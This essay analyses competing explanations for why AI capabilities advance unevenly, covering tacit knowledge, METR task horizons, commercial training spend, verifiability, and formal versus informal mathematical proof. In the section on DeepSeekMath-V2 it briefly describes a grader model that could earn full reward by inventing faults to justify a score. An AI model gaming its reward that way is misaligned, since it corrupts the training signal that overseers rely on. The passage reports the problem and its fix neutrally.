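The modern version applies the test to training text. A language model learns from what people have put into words, so whatever they know but can't put into words is missing. This includes manual skill, such as much laboratory technique; context, such as the half of Toner's grants job that consists of knowing whom to ask; and judgment, such as a doctor's sense that a patient is getting worse. A large amount of writing about a skill doesn't solve this, because someone could read every book on cycling and still be unable to ride a bike.

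Some of these forecasts match those of the verifiability explanation. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that their index of how feasible it is for AI to learn a job by RL averages 42.9 for mid-level positions, 37.0 for entry-level ones and 34.2 for executives. An executive's decisions are hard to check as well as hard to explain, so slow progress on executive work wouldn't help much in choosing between the tacit-knowledge and verifiability explanations.

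### Unrecorded skill and inexpressible skill

The definition of tacit knowledge covers both skills that people *do not* put into words and skills that they *cannot*, which have different remedies. An office may have no written record of who approves which expense, but a clerk could write one in an afternoon. A cyclist could not teach someone to ride by writing down how to balance, no matter how long they spent on it.

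The main difference between the two explanations is how much recordings, demonstrations and computer logs should help. They should remove the obstacle if it is missing data, but help only in part if some skill is hard to express.

Companies have started to test whether training data can capture tacit knowledge. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite reports that OpenAI expects to train systems on recordings of professionals doing their daily work, and that Meta has begun capturing its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots. Other firms hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to label training data. Farboodi and colleagues think that such data may encode tacit know-how, and that the need for hired experts may be a "cold start" problem that ends once AI can do the task at all.

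In one variant of their model, a cold start could require a lot of data. AI productivity is zero until f × D^η exceeds a threshold C, so a task needs (C/f)^(1/η) units of data before AI is any use. With η at 0.2, doubling the threshold multiplies the data requirement by 32. A task where C/f is 2 needs 32 units, and one where it is 4 needs 1,024.

Polanyi's paper gives some support to both sides. He argued that motion studies, which break a skill into its elementary movements, are always incomplete because the learner must still discover the knack of coordinating those movements. He also held that instructions leave a gap that pupils must bridge by their own effort. Both points suggest that recordings would help only partly.

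But in two of his cases, recordings captured what words could not. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from pictures and recognized him only after seeing a film of him walking. In the other case, a laboratory subject learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for him to feel. The experimenters detected the twitch by amplifying its electrical signal a million times. So an instrument can record a skill that its owner cannot describe or even notice. Polanyi's claim was about what people can put into words, and the pupils he describes learn to ride, swim and diagnose from examples and practice.

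### The reply from image recognition

Neural networks learn in a comparable way. Nobody has written a reliable set of rules for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, so developers give a network many photographs that people have labeled. The network guesses a label, training adjusts its internal numbers to make the right label more likely, and after enough examples it labels new photographs correctly. The people who supplied the labels never had to explain how they told the animals apart. Autor saw machine learning as a way around the paradox.

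This reply refutes the strong version of the tacit-knowledge explanation, because people's inability to describe a skill doesn't stop a machine from learning it if they can demonstrate it often enough.

The tacit-knowledge explanation still holds in a narrower form, because image recognition is an unusually favorable case. The photograph contains everything the labeler used, and the label is the complete answer. A hospital record contains a patient's test results and the doctor's decision, but not how the patient looked or sounded. In percussion, an example Polanyi used, a doctor taps the body and interprets both the sound and the feel, so even a good audio recording would lose part of the information. Skilled movement is also difficult to learn from experts alone, because their demonstrations include few examples of recovering from a beginner's mistakes.

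A defender of data abundance can answer that better sensors and more practice would fix these problems too. That may be true in the long run, but a forecast for 2028 depends on the recordings that companies will actually make. Defenders of the tacit-knowledge explanation can still usefully claim that, for some jobs, adding more recordings *of the available kind* will stop helping well before the system reaches expert level.

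Suppose a system fails 40% of the tasks in some job, and its developer collects ten times and then a hundred times as many recordings. The table compares three invented forecasts. In the first, failures fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data, like the squared error in Gans's model. In the second, they fall at the slower rate in Farboodi and colleagues' simulations. The third assumes that 30 of the 40 percentage points come from something the recordings leave out, so only the other 10 fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data.

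| Recordings | Data abundance, fast returns | Data abundance, slow returns | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's amount | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 times as many | 4% | 25% | 31% |
| 100 times as many | 0.4% | 16% | 30% |

The first tenfold increase in data would quickly show whether returns are fast. It would not reliably distinguish slow returns from a tacit limit, because a test of 200 tasks has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. A second tenfold increase would, because the two forecasts would then be 16% and 30%. A hundredfold increase is feasible when there is little data to begin with. For example, six people could expand a set of recordings from 100 hours to 10,000 in about a year.

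The developer would also have to train the same starting model on each amount. If it trained a newer model on the extra recordings, the baseline explanation, that models improve together, could account for the gain.

### Forecasts for text-rich and text-poor work

A field can have much or little text whether or not its experts can explain their skill, so there are four kinds of work to forecast.

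| Kind of work | Example | If data abundance is right | If tacit knowledge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much text, easy to explain | Preparing tax returns | Strong | Strong |
| Much text, hard to explain | Diagnosing patients in person | Nearly as strong as other well-recorded work | Strong on textbook questions, much weaker with patients |
| Little text, easy to explain | One office's own procedures | Weak until someone collects many records | Quick gains once someone writes a short guide |
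| Little text, hard to explain | Hands-on craft work | Weak now, improving as recordings accumulate | Weak now, then a small gain and a plateau |

The tax and craft rows provide little evidence today because both explanations fit the present state of each. The craft row will become informative only once the recordings exist. The other two rows can provide evidence sooner.

Many medical benchmarks consist of written cases, in which a clinician has already decided which signs matter and put them into words. Both explanations predict high scores on such cases, so a more informative test would compare a system's diagnostic accuracy on written cases with its accuracy when it has to gather the information from the same patients itself.

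The office example tests how much data a model needs. Suppose a model is given a two-page guide to a procedure that appears nowhere in its training data. If it then performs almost as well as an experienced clerk, it had lacked an explanation of the procedure and didn't need a large stock of past cases. If it still needs hundreds of worked examples, that supports the data-abundance explanation. A defender of that explanation could object that the model can follow the guide only because it has seen so many others. That objection is a claim about transfer, so the forecast should state in advance how much transfer it assumes.

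The data-abundance explanation is harder to apply to power plant control rooms, because operators write little but their instruments may log a great deal. Unless a forecaster decides before the result comes in whether those logs count as data, the explanation will fit either outcome.

Defenders of the tacit-knowledge explanation have a similar loophole, because they can call any failure "tacit" after the fact and decide that any success was explainable all along. An experiment with people could remove it. Researchers would ask experts to write the best guide they can, give it to novices, and measure how much of the gap between novices and experts it closes. If novices score 30%, experts 90%, and novices with the guide 80%, the guide closes 50 of the 60 points, and the forecaster should class the skill as mostly explainable. If the guide raises novices only to 40%, most of the skill is hard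 to put into words, and someone who holds the tacit-knowledge explanation should predict, before any company begins recording, that capability will plateau.

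## The task-horizon explanation

To forecast when AI will be able to do a job, someone who holds the task-horizon explanation needs to know only how long the job takes a skilled person and how fast the limit on task length is rising. They can ignore what people have recorded or can explain about the job.

Length could matter because longer tasks have more steps that depend on earlier ones. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It will finish a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 69-step task half the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. If its error rate halves, it will finish a 138-step task half the time. Halving the error rate at regular intervals would therefore double the task length at the same intervals, in every field at once. This is close to the baseline view that models simply improve together, but it is more specific because it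 can be used to predict when models will reach each task length.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR, which introduced the measure, begins by timing people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which in simplified form is:

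log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. When t equals h, the log-odds are 0 and the model succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 on METR's original tasks. At that value, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

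Length leaves a lot unexplained even on METR's own tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined its chance of success, it would have succeeded about half the time on each task near its horizon.

In 2025, METR estimated that the task horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though it corrected an error in its fitting method in March. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

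If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every seven months, it will reach about nine working weeks at the end of 2028. It would reach about two working years if it doubled every four months, and about 19 years if it doubled every 89 days. The explanation therefore gives a specific forecast, but small differences in the assumed doubling time change it greatly.

METR now has trouble measuring the horizon. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are long enough for the model to fail.

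*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If this is right, doublings do not all represent equal progress, and some of the early growth was easier than it looked.

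METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for instance, its staff found none of them useful.

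### The same growth from different starting points

The July 2025 comparison tested whether the trend held outside METR's own tasks. METR estimated how long people take to do the tasks in nine existing benchmarks. Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a desktop program, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

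A gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, or about two years at the four-month rate. A forecaster who knew only a task's length would have been wrong by about two years on computer use. The explanation did better on the growth rate, which was similar across most of the fields, but something other than length must account for the gap. METR mentions poor tools as one possibility, since 75% of failures on one computer-use benchmark were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks. This evidence is limited because METR had to assume a value of β wherever it had only overall scores, and it had just one or two benchmarks with short horizons.

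Task length hardly mattered in some tests. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, probably because a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. METR concluded that a horizon is not a suitable measure in such cases.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since reported figures for real work inside the company. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The October rate was therefore 11 points lower for tasks twice as long, which corresponds to a β of about 0.46, fairly close to METR's 0.6. But success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, though some of that spread may come from differences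 in task length.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the blogger Ramez Naam uses company data to argue that METR's measurements are misleading. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Removing a factor of ten would still leave a substantial gap of three to four times. This fits with *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

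### A curve that is nearly flat

The most direct challenge to the explanation is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech research group. The study covered 6,648 tasks from the O\*NET database of US occupations, keeping only those where a language model could plausibly save time. An AI model wrote realistic examples of each task, and 41 language models answered them in at most 700 words. People with experience of the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, producing 60,845 ratings. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

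Across all models, 60% of answers reached that level, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered the rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. The fitted curve is:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

T is the human time in minutes. Minutes fit because the formula gives a 60% success rate for the median task, which took 2.75 hours (165 minutes). With T in hours, it would give 71%.

The 50% horizon is the task length T at which the log-odds are 0. There, log₁₀(T) is 1.02 / 0.27, or about 3.78, so T is about 6,000 minutes (100 hours). If a slightly better model raises the 1.02 to 1.12, success on the median task rises by only 2.4 points, but the horizon grows to about 234 hours, 2.3 times as long. The table compares this slope with the steeper one that Mertens and colleagues obtained by refitting METR's data.

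| | Job tasks rated by workers | METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for each tenfold increase in length | −0.27 | −1.08 |
| Drop from 60% success when a task is ten times longer | 6.6 points | 26 points |
| Effect on the 50% horizon of adding 0.1 to the log-odds | 2.3 times longer | 1.2 times longer |

(METR's average β of 0.6 per doubling works out at about −2.0 per tenfold increase, which is steeper still.)

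The flat curve makes the horizon a poor guide to the speed of progress on such tasks. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Measured as a horizon, that improvement is a doubling every 2.7 months, or more than a fortyfold increase overall. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates. If the trend continues, they expect models to complete most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, a forecast they describe as an upper bound.

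In the survey, task length also predicted success less well than the type of work did. Success ranged from 49.8% on legal tasks to 69.0% on installation and repair tasks, and length alone would produce a gap that large only if one task were about a thousand times longer than the other. The survey found gradual gains at every length, whereas under a forecast based on length alone, long tasks would go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding.

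However, the survey may have removed much of what makes long work difficult. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, so a task that takes a person 25 hours, most of them spent gathering documents, could become a short piece of writing. The times were also the workers' own estimates, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the workers' errors would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5, to hide a slope as steep as the one in METR's data. They think the difference more likely comes from the kind of task, since METR's tasks mostly have definite answers and job tasks often don't. The OpenAI figures support a middle position, in which length matters a great deal when an agent works through a project and much less when it only writes an answer.

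### Long tasks that are cheap to check

Verifier's law is the claim that AI improves fastest on work that is easy to check. It and the horizon explanation lead to different forecasts for long software projects that are easy to check. If length is what matters, a model with a 12-hour horizon should be unable to complete a one-year project, however easy it is to check.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks such projects are already within reach. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he divides tasks into three classes:

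- tasks that the AI itself can check easily and cheaply while it works
- tasks that a developer can readily check for training or testing, but that the AI can't easily check for itself
- tasks that are harder to check

He thinks performance drops much more between the top two classes than between the bottom two. When a check is available, an AI system can write tests, find what fails, fix it and repeat, so a mistake no longer ruins the project. Length matters in the 99% example because of the assumption that the model can't recover from errors, which doesn't hold in this case.

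Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on checkable software tasks that need no new ideas than on METR's tasks, and said a gap of well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of general progress. METR also scores its tasks automatically, so the advantage seems to come largely from checks the AI can use while it works.

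His evidence includes two software projects of his own, each of which he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. The AI system did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code quality was low and he sometimes had to tell it to keep going. He also cited unpublished results from METR and Epoch AI on copying existing software, the kind of work in Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark. Copying suits this method especially well because the copy can be checked against the original program.

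All this rests largely on one researcher's judgment of how long people would have taken. A rival explanation, also based on task length, is that these projects are easy to split up. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could do them in parallel. By the same reasoning, a program with hundreds of nearly independent features may be hundreds of short tasks, and a horizon of a few hours would be enough for each. Greenblatt partly agrees, saying that much software consists of many different things to do, and that distributed systems and algorithm-heavy software are much harder to build step by step.

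A useful test would need long tasks that are either checkable or easy to split, but not both. A database in which every part depends on how the others handle simultaneous changes is checkable but hard to split. Five hundred museum captions are easy to split, but no program can judge whether a caption is good. If success depends on splitting, models should manage the captions as soon as they can write one good caption, and struggle with the database. If it depends on checking, they should manage the database first. Greenblatt tried something close to the database case, an AI research task that was easy to check but whose existing solution was already well optimized. The system made only a few days' to just over a week's progress. Being easy to check was clearly not enough, although he blames a shortage of good ideas more than difficulty splitting the work.

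Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on fairly difficult tasks of this favorable kind would be "years to decades", but the 90% horizon would be only hours or days. His earlier expectations had been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, posted in August 2025, he reported that the very fast progress he had thought possible that year, especially on easily checked programming, had not happened.

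METR's November results agree with the direction of the forecast, since models kept improving on checkable tasks and lagged on judgment. They don't show whether the forecast's number is right, because the forecast excludes open-ended tasks and tasks that need new ideas. To score the forecast fairly, someone would have to choose the projects, estimate the human time for each, and record which ones need new ideas, all before any model attempts them.

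## The commercial-effort explanation

The commercial-effort explanation holds that models are good at whatever developers choose to train them on, and that developers choose skills that customers will pay for and that are convenient to train. On this view, models are usually weak at a skill because nobody has spent the money to train it yet. Forecasts based on this explanation therefore require little besides information about what AI companies are doing, which forecasts based on task length don't need.

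In the talk that led to his product formula, Karpathy said that labs have probably passed over many checkable tasks with little economic value. He also treats checkability as a matter of degree, suggesting that even for writing, a panel of language models could act as judges and produce something reasonable. If he is right, companies can make hard-to-check tasks easier to check by spending money, and a forecaster should ask which companies have a reason to do so.

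He gives coding style as an example of a gap that nobody has paid to close. He finds that models write working code that is bloated and full of copied passages, and when he asked one to keep simplifying his program, it couldn't. He guesses that training includes no reward for elegance, or only a poor one. He sees no fundamental obstacle to improvement and says the labs "just haven't done it yet."

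### What it costs to add a skill

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, describes the labor needed to improve models. He writes that progress became harder once developers had used nearly all the open text on the web. A laboratory that wants a model to write in a particular programming language, or to comment sensibly on a niche in healthcare or finance, may have to find or generate a lot of data about it. Researchers then clean the data, remove duplicates and paraphrase passages. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it practices a narrow set of tasks.

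Ng expects this piecemeal work to keep progress rapid, helped by limited generalization. The order of progress would then depend largely on what developers work on first.

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, asked 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them about this work. The table combines their answers with two published estimates.

| Item | Reported cost |
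|---|---|
| One training task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 |

The computing estimate comes from Mechanize, a start-up that sells environments and so gains if customers believe that cheap tasks waste expensive computing power. If the estimate is right, a $200 task costs about $2,600 once a developer has trained on it, and a $2,000 task costs about $4,400.

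The totals are less certain. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. The news site ForkLog reported that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. It also reported that about a fifth of the specialists at Labelbox, which supplies them to OpenAI and others, earn over $90 an hour. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Surge, a data-labeling company, had revenue of $1.2 billion the previous year.

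None of these figures is broken down into finance, law and medicine, although the explanation leads to a different forecast for each. They also leave out most of what developers spend. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and a company can direct that computing power to a domain without buying new environments.

### The chess data

Holders of this view most often cite Karpathy's story that chess data was behind GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess. OpenAI researchers confirmed part of it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves, and only games by players with an Elo chess rating of at least 1800, the level of a strong club player, so someone selected them on purpose. The paper's description of the data doesn't include the number of games or what GPT-3.5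 had seen, so it can't establish that the games caused the improvement.

GPT-3.5 may also have been better at chess than the story implies. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimated rating of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If that is correct, the older model had probably learned from many games too.

The same paper contains stronger evidence that targeted training works. Its researchers trained a version of Llama, Meta's language model, on chess and estimated its rating at 2630, higher than about 90% of human grandmasters. But the kind of training seems to matter as well as the amount. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites an attempt to teach chess by RL that stalled at 25–30% of puzzles solved. The researchers who made that attempt suspected that ordinary models lack an internal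 picture of the board for RL to build on. A defender of data abundance would say that models get that picture from recorded games.

### Money follows the other causes

Developers concentrate their money on certain kinds of work. A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that laboratories "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". They started with mathematics and code, then moved to office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. All of these are easier to score than most work, and code also has abundant data. The other causes of uneven capability may therefore act by influencing where developers direct their effort.

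Suppose developers spend $100 million on spreadsheet work, which is easy to check, and scores rise by 40 points. Suppose they also spend $10 million on negotiating contracts, which is hard to check, and scores rise by 4. Both domains gained 4 points per $10 million, so checkability may have affected progress only by influencing how much developers spent on each. An analyst who compared only checkability and progress would attribute the whole difference to checkability itself.

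Spending another $90 million on contracts would test this explanation. If the score rises by about 36 more points, spending explains the gap. If it rises by 5, a dollar buys less improvement where checking is hard, and verifiability matters apart from spending. Companies rarely run this test because they have little reason to spend heavily where they expect poor returns.

Models' existing abilities can also influence where developers spend money. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a model to succeed on a new training task at least 2–3% of the time, since RL needs some successes. Developers therefore buy tasks that models can already almost do. Improvement would tend to follow the purchase even if general progress would soon have produced it anyway.

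### A checkable domain that lagged

The commercial-effort explanation leads to two forecasts that the others don't. AI capability should lag in a checkable domain that nobody pays for, and it should improve in a hard-to-check domain soon after large spending begins.

Chess is a good example of the lag. An engine can grade any move in any position almost for free, and Lesort and colleagues tested six ways of improving prompts on eight models for around $800. Chess has all five of Wei's properties, so under verifier's law it should be among the first tasks AI masters. But in *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best model tested had an Elo of 758, about the level of an average online player and much weaker than models' results in code and mathematics. The benchmark required whole games, and the weakest models lost only because they made too many invalid moves or took too many turns.

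Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids much of that problem by requiring a single move in each of 100 new positions. In December 2025 no frontier model reached 40%. Five human players rated 1700 to 2400 each tried a sample somewhat harder than the full set, and together solved 57 of 99.

The gap then narrowed quickly. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 64% on the puzzles that July. The same model scored 83% on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's research mathematics test, which very few people could attempt, so its abilities were still uneven by human standards.

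If OpenAI trained Sol on chess, the gain fits the commercial-effort explanation. Otherwise, the gain came from transfer and is evidence for the baseline. In *LLM CHESS*, the models that reason at length before answering did best, and developers first trained that skill on mathematics and code, which is some evidence for transfer. But developers also have prestige to gain from working on chess, because Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle publicly rank models at it, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

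A clear example of the second forecast is harder to find. Computer use comes closest. Suppliers expected a surge of training tasks in office software, and OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 test, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. But the verifiability explanation would have led to the same forecast, because a grader can compare a finished spreadsheet with a reference copy.

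Coding style would be a better test. It has obvious commercial value, but it is hard to check because many programs pass the same tests and only some are well designed. If laboratories start buying tasks graded for good design, the effort explanation implies that project maintainers should soon accept a larger share of AI-written changes. Skills that are just as hard to check but receive no funding should improve less.

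### Spending that outsiders can't see

Forecasters need to know how developers spend their money, but developers seldom disclose it. In Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments from outside suppliers, at most a tenth of the reported $1 billion. Both figures could be right, because the $1 billion is a plan for all environments and the estimate covers only two kinds of purchase. Barber and Denain found that laboratories are also building more environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret. Even the suppliers often don't know how customers use what they sell.

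This secrecy makes it easy to name spending as the cause after the fact. When a model gets better at something, a defender of this explanation can say that the developer must have trained it on that, and when it doesn't, that the developer hasn't bothered yet. Karpathy's remark about coding style is an example of the second claim. To avoid this, a forecaster would have to record public signs of effort before results arrive, such as job advertisements and partnerships like the one between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories.

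Progress has also been slow in some well-funded domains. Car makers and technology companies have spent heavily on self-driving, yet in METR's comparison the time horizon of Tesla's system grew far more slowly than those for mathematics and programming. Funding for robotics and legal AI raises the same question of whether spending explains progress. A defender of the commercial-effort explanation can answer that driving needs more money than programming, but then something other than money determines how much progress a dollar buys. The likeliest candidates are the difficulty of checking results and the supply of data, which are both rival explanations.

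Mathematics may pose the opposite problem. One person told Barber and Denain that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, yet results in mathematics kept improving through 2026. This is only one person's impression of a secretive market, and it wouldn't cover work inside the laboratories.

### When a model can do the work but nobody can check it

Money might make a model capable without making its work worth much. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to check results becomes the scarce resource once AI can produce them cheaply. Verifier's law concerns scoring attempts during training, whereas these economists are concerned with a person checking finished work. They give each task two costs:

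cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

cost to verify = w × t / S

H is the task's complexity, roughly how many hard-to-measure things the right answer depends on. K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is proprietary data. In the second formula, w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was good, and S is the expert's experience.

For an expert with S equal to 1 who earns $100 an hour, verification costs $100 if errors take an hour to appear. If they take a working year of 2,000 hours, it costs $200,000, because the expert remains responsible for the result throughout. More experience reduces the cost only if wages rise proportionally less than experience does. Over the same year, verification by an expert with twice the experience and three times the wage costs $300,000.

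A task is cheap to automate if automating it costs less than the human wage, and affordable to verify if checking the work costs less than the check is worth. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

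Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use unchecked work in the Runaway Risk Zone because competition makes it profitable. Output there rises, but its real value may not. A forecaster who treats wide use of AI in a field as proof of capability could therefore be badly wrong. The model is theoretical, and complexity and experience have no natural units, so forecasters can't yet use it to place a real task near the boundary between zones.

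Commercial effort enters the model through P. Firms will often pay to measure complex work only if they can keep the profits, and experts who turn their know-how into training data make their own jobs cheaper to automate. But buying data does not shorten t. For example, a company could pay for a model to pick start-ups, but its investors would still wait years to learn whether the picks were good.

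Catalini and colleagues also point out that the first widely adopted AI products had output that people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Revenue from those products gives developers a reason to keep improving them. Verifiability may therefore affect developers' spending through customer demand as well as through RL. Glancing at a picture provides a poor training signal, but if a glance is enough to satisfy buyers, their purchases can still help fund training.

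## Formal and informal mathematical proof

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison than chess or computer use, because people can prove the same theorem informally or formally, and the explanations disagree about which kind of proof AI should master first. An informal proof is the ordinary kind, an argument in words and symbols that other mathematicians read and judge. A formal proof is far more detailed and is written in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step.

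Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean relies on a kernel, a small section of code that tests each step of a proof against basic axioms of logic. The kernel's verdicts are objective, fast and almost free of noise, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. The kernel has all of Wei's five properties except continuous reward, since it rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects a page of nonsense. No program can check an informal proof this way.

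There is far more training data for informal proof than for formal proof. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code. That is tiny compared with the textbooks, papers and lecture notes that mathematicians have written in prose. Formal proofs also take longer to write. Researchers spent about 20 work-years formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres.

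The verifiability explanation predicts that formal systems will lead. The data-abundance explanation predicts that informal systems will, as does the task-horizon explanation, since proving the same theorem is a longer task in Lean. The commercial-effort explanation predicts a lead for whichever kind developers fund, so it gives no forecast until we know which kind that is.

### Two ways to score a proof

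Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is trained with rewards from Lean's kernel. The system receives a statement in Lean and proposes a step, and Lean returns whatever is left to prove. This repeats until the proof is complete or time runs out. Training then makes the system more likely to choose the kinds of steps that led to finished proofs.

RL of this kind needs a large supply of problems but no written solutions. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Google DeepMind described using a language model to translate about a million informal problems into about 80 million formal ones. Bad translations did little harm because each was still a precise statement that the system could try to prove or disprove. The shortage of formal text therefore mattered less than one might expect from the size of Mathlib.

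For informal proofs, a developer can train a model to be the grader. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for DeepSeekMath-V2, which it released in November 2025. Experts scored a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader listed the faults it found in each proof and gave its own score, and its reward depended on how close the two scores were:

reward = 1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

The grader could earn full reward by inventing faults that justified the right score. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to judge whether the listed faults were real, and multiplied the grader's reward by that model's score. The finished grader then scored proofs from a proof-writing model. DeepSeek also rewarded the proof-writing model for assessing its own proofs accurately, which encouraged it to find and fix faults before submitting.

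A trained grader makes more errors than a kernel, and those errors matter most on hard problems, where few attempts are correct. Suppose 1 in 100 attempts is correct, and a grader passes 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will pass 95 correct proofs and 495 wrong ones, so only 16% of the proofs rewarded in training will be correct. Requiring three graders to agree would raise this to about 99% if their errors were independent, but copies of one model tend to miss the same mistakes. A kernel passes almost no wrong proofs, so it stays useful even when correct ones are very rare.

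### The Olympiads of 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the most comparable scores. School students get six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard in July 2024 using Lean and Mathlib, as the Lean project's timeline records, with help from a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2. A year later, general language models writing in prose did better. Google DeepMind entered Deep Think, a version of Gemini, and OpenAI tested an experimental model under conditions described in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The formal systems Seed-Prover, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, attempted the same problems.

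| System | Olympiad | Kind of proof | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | Formal | 28 of 42 | People translated the problems; the slowest took three days |
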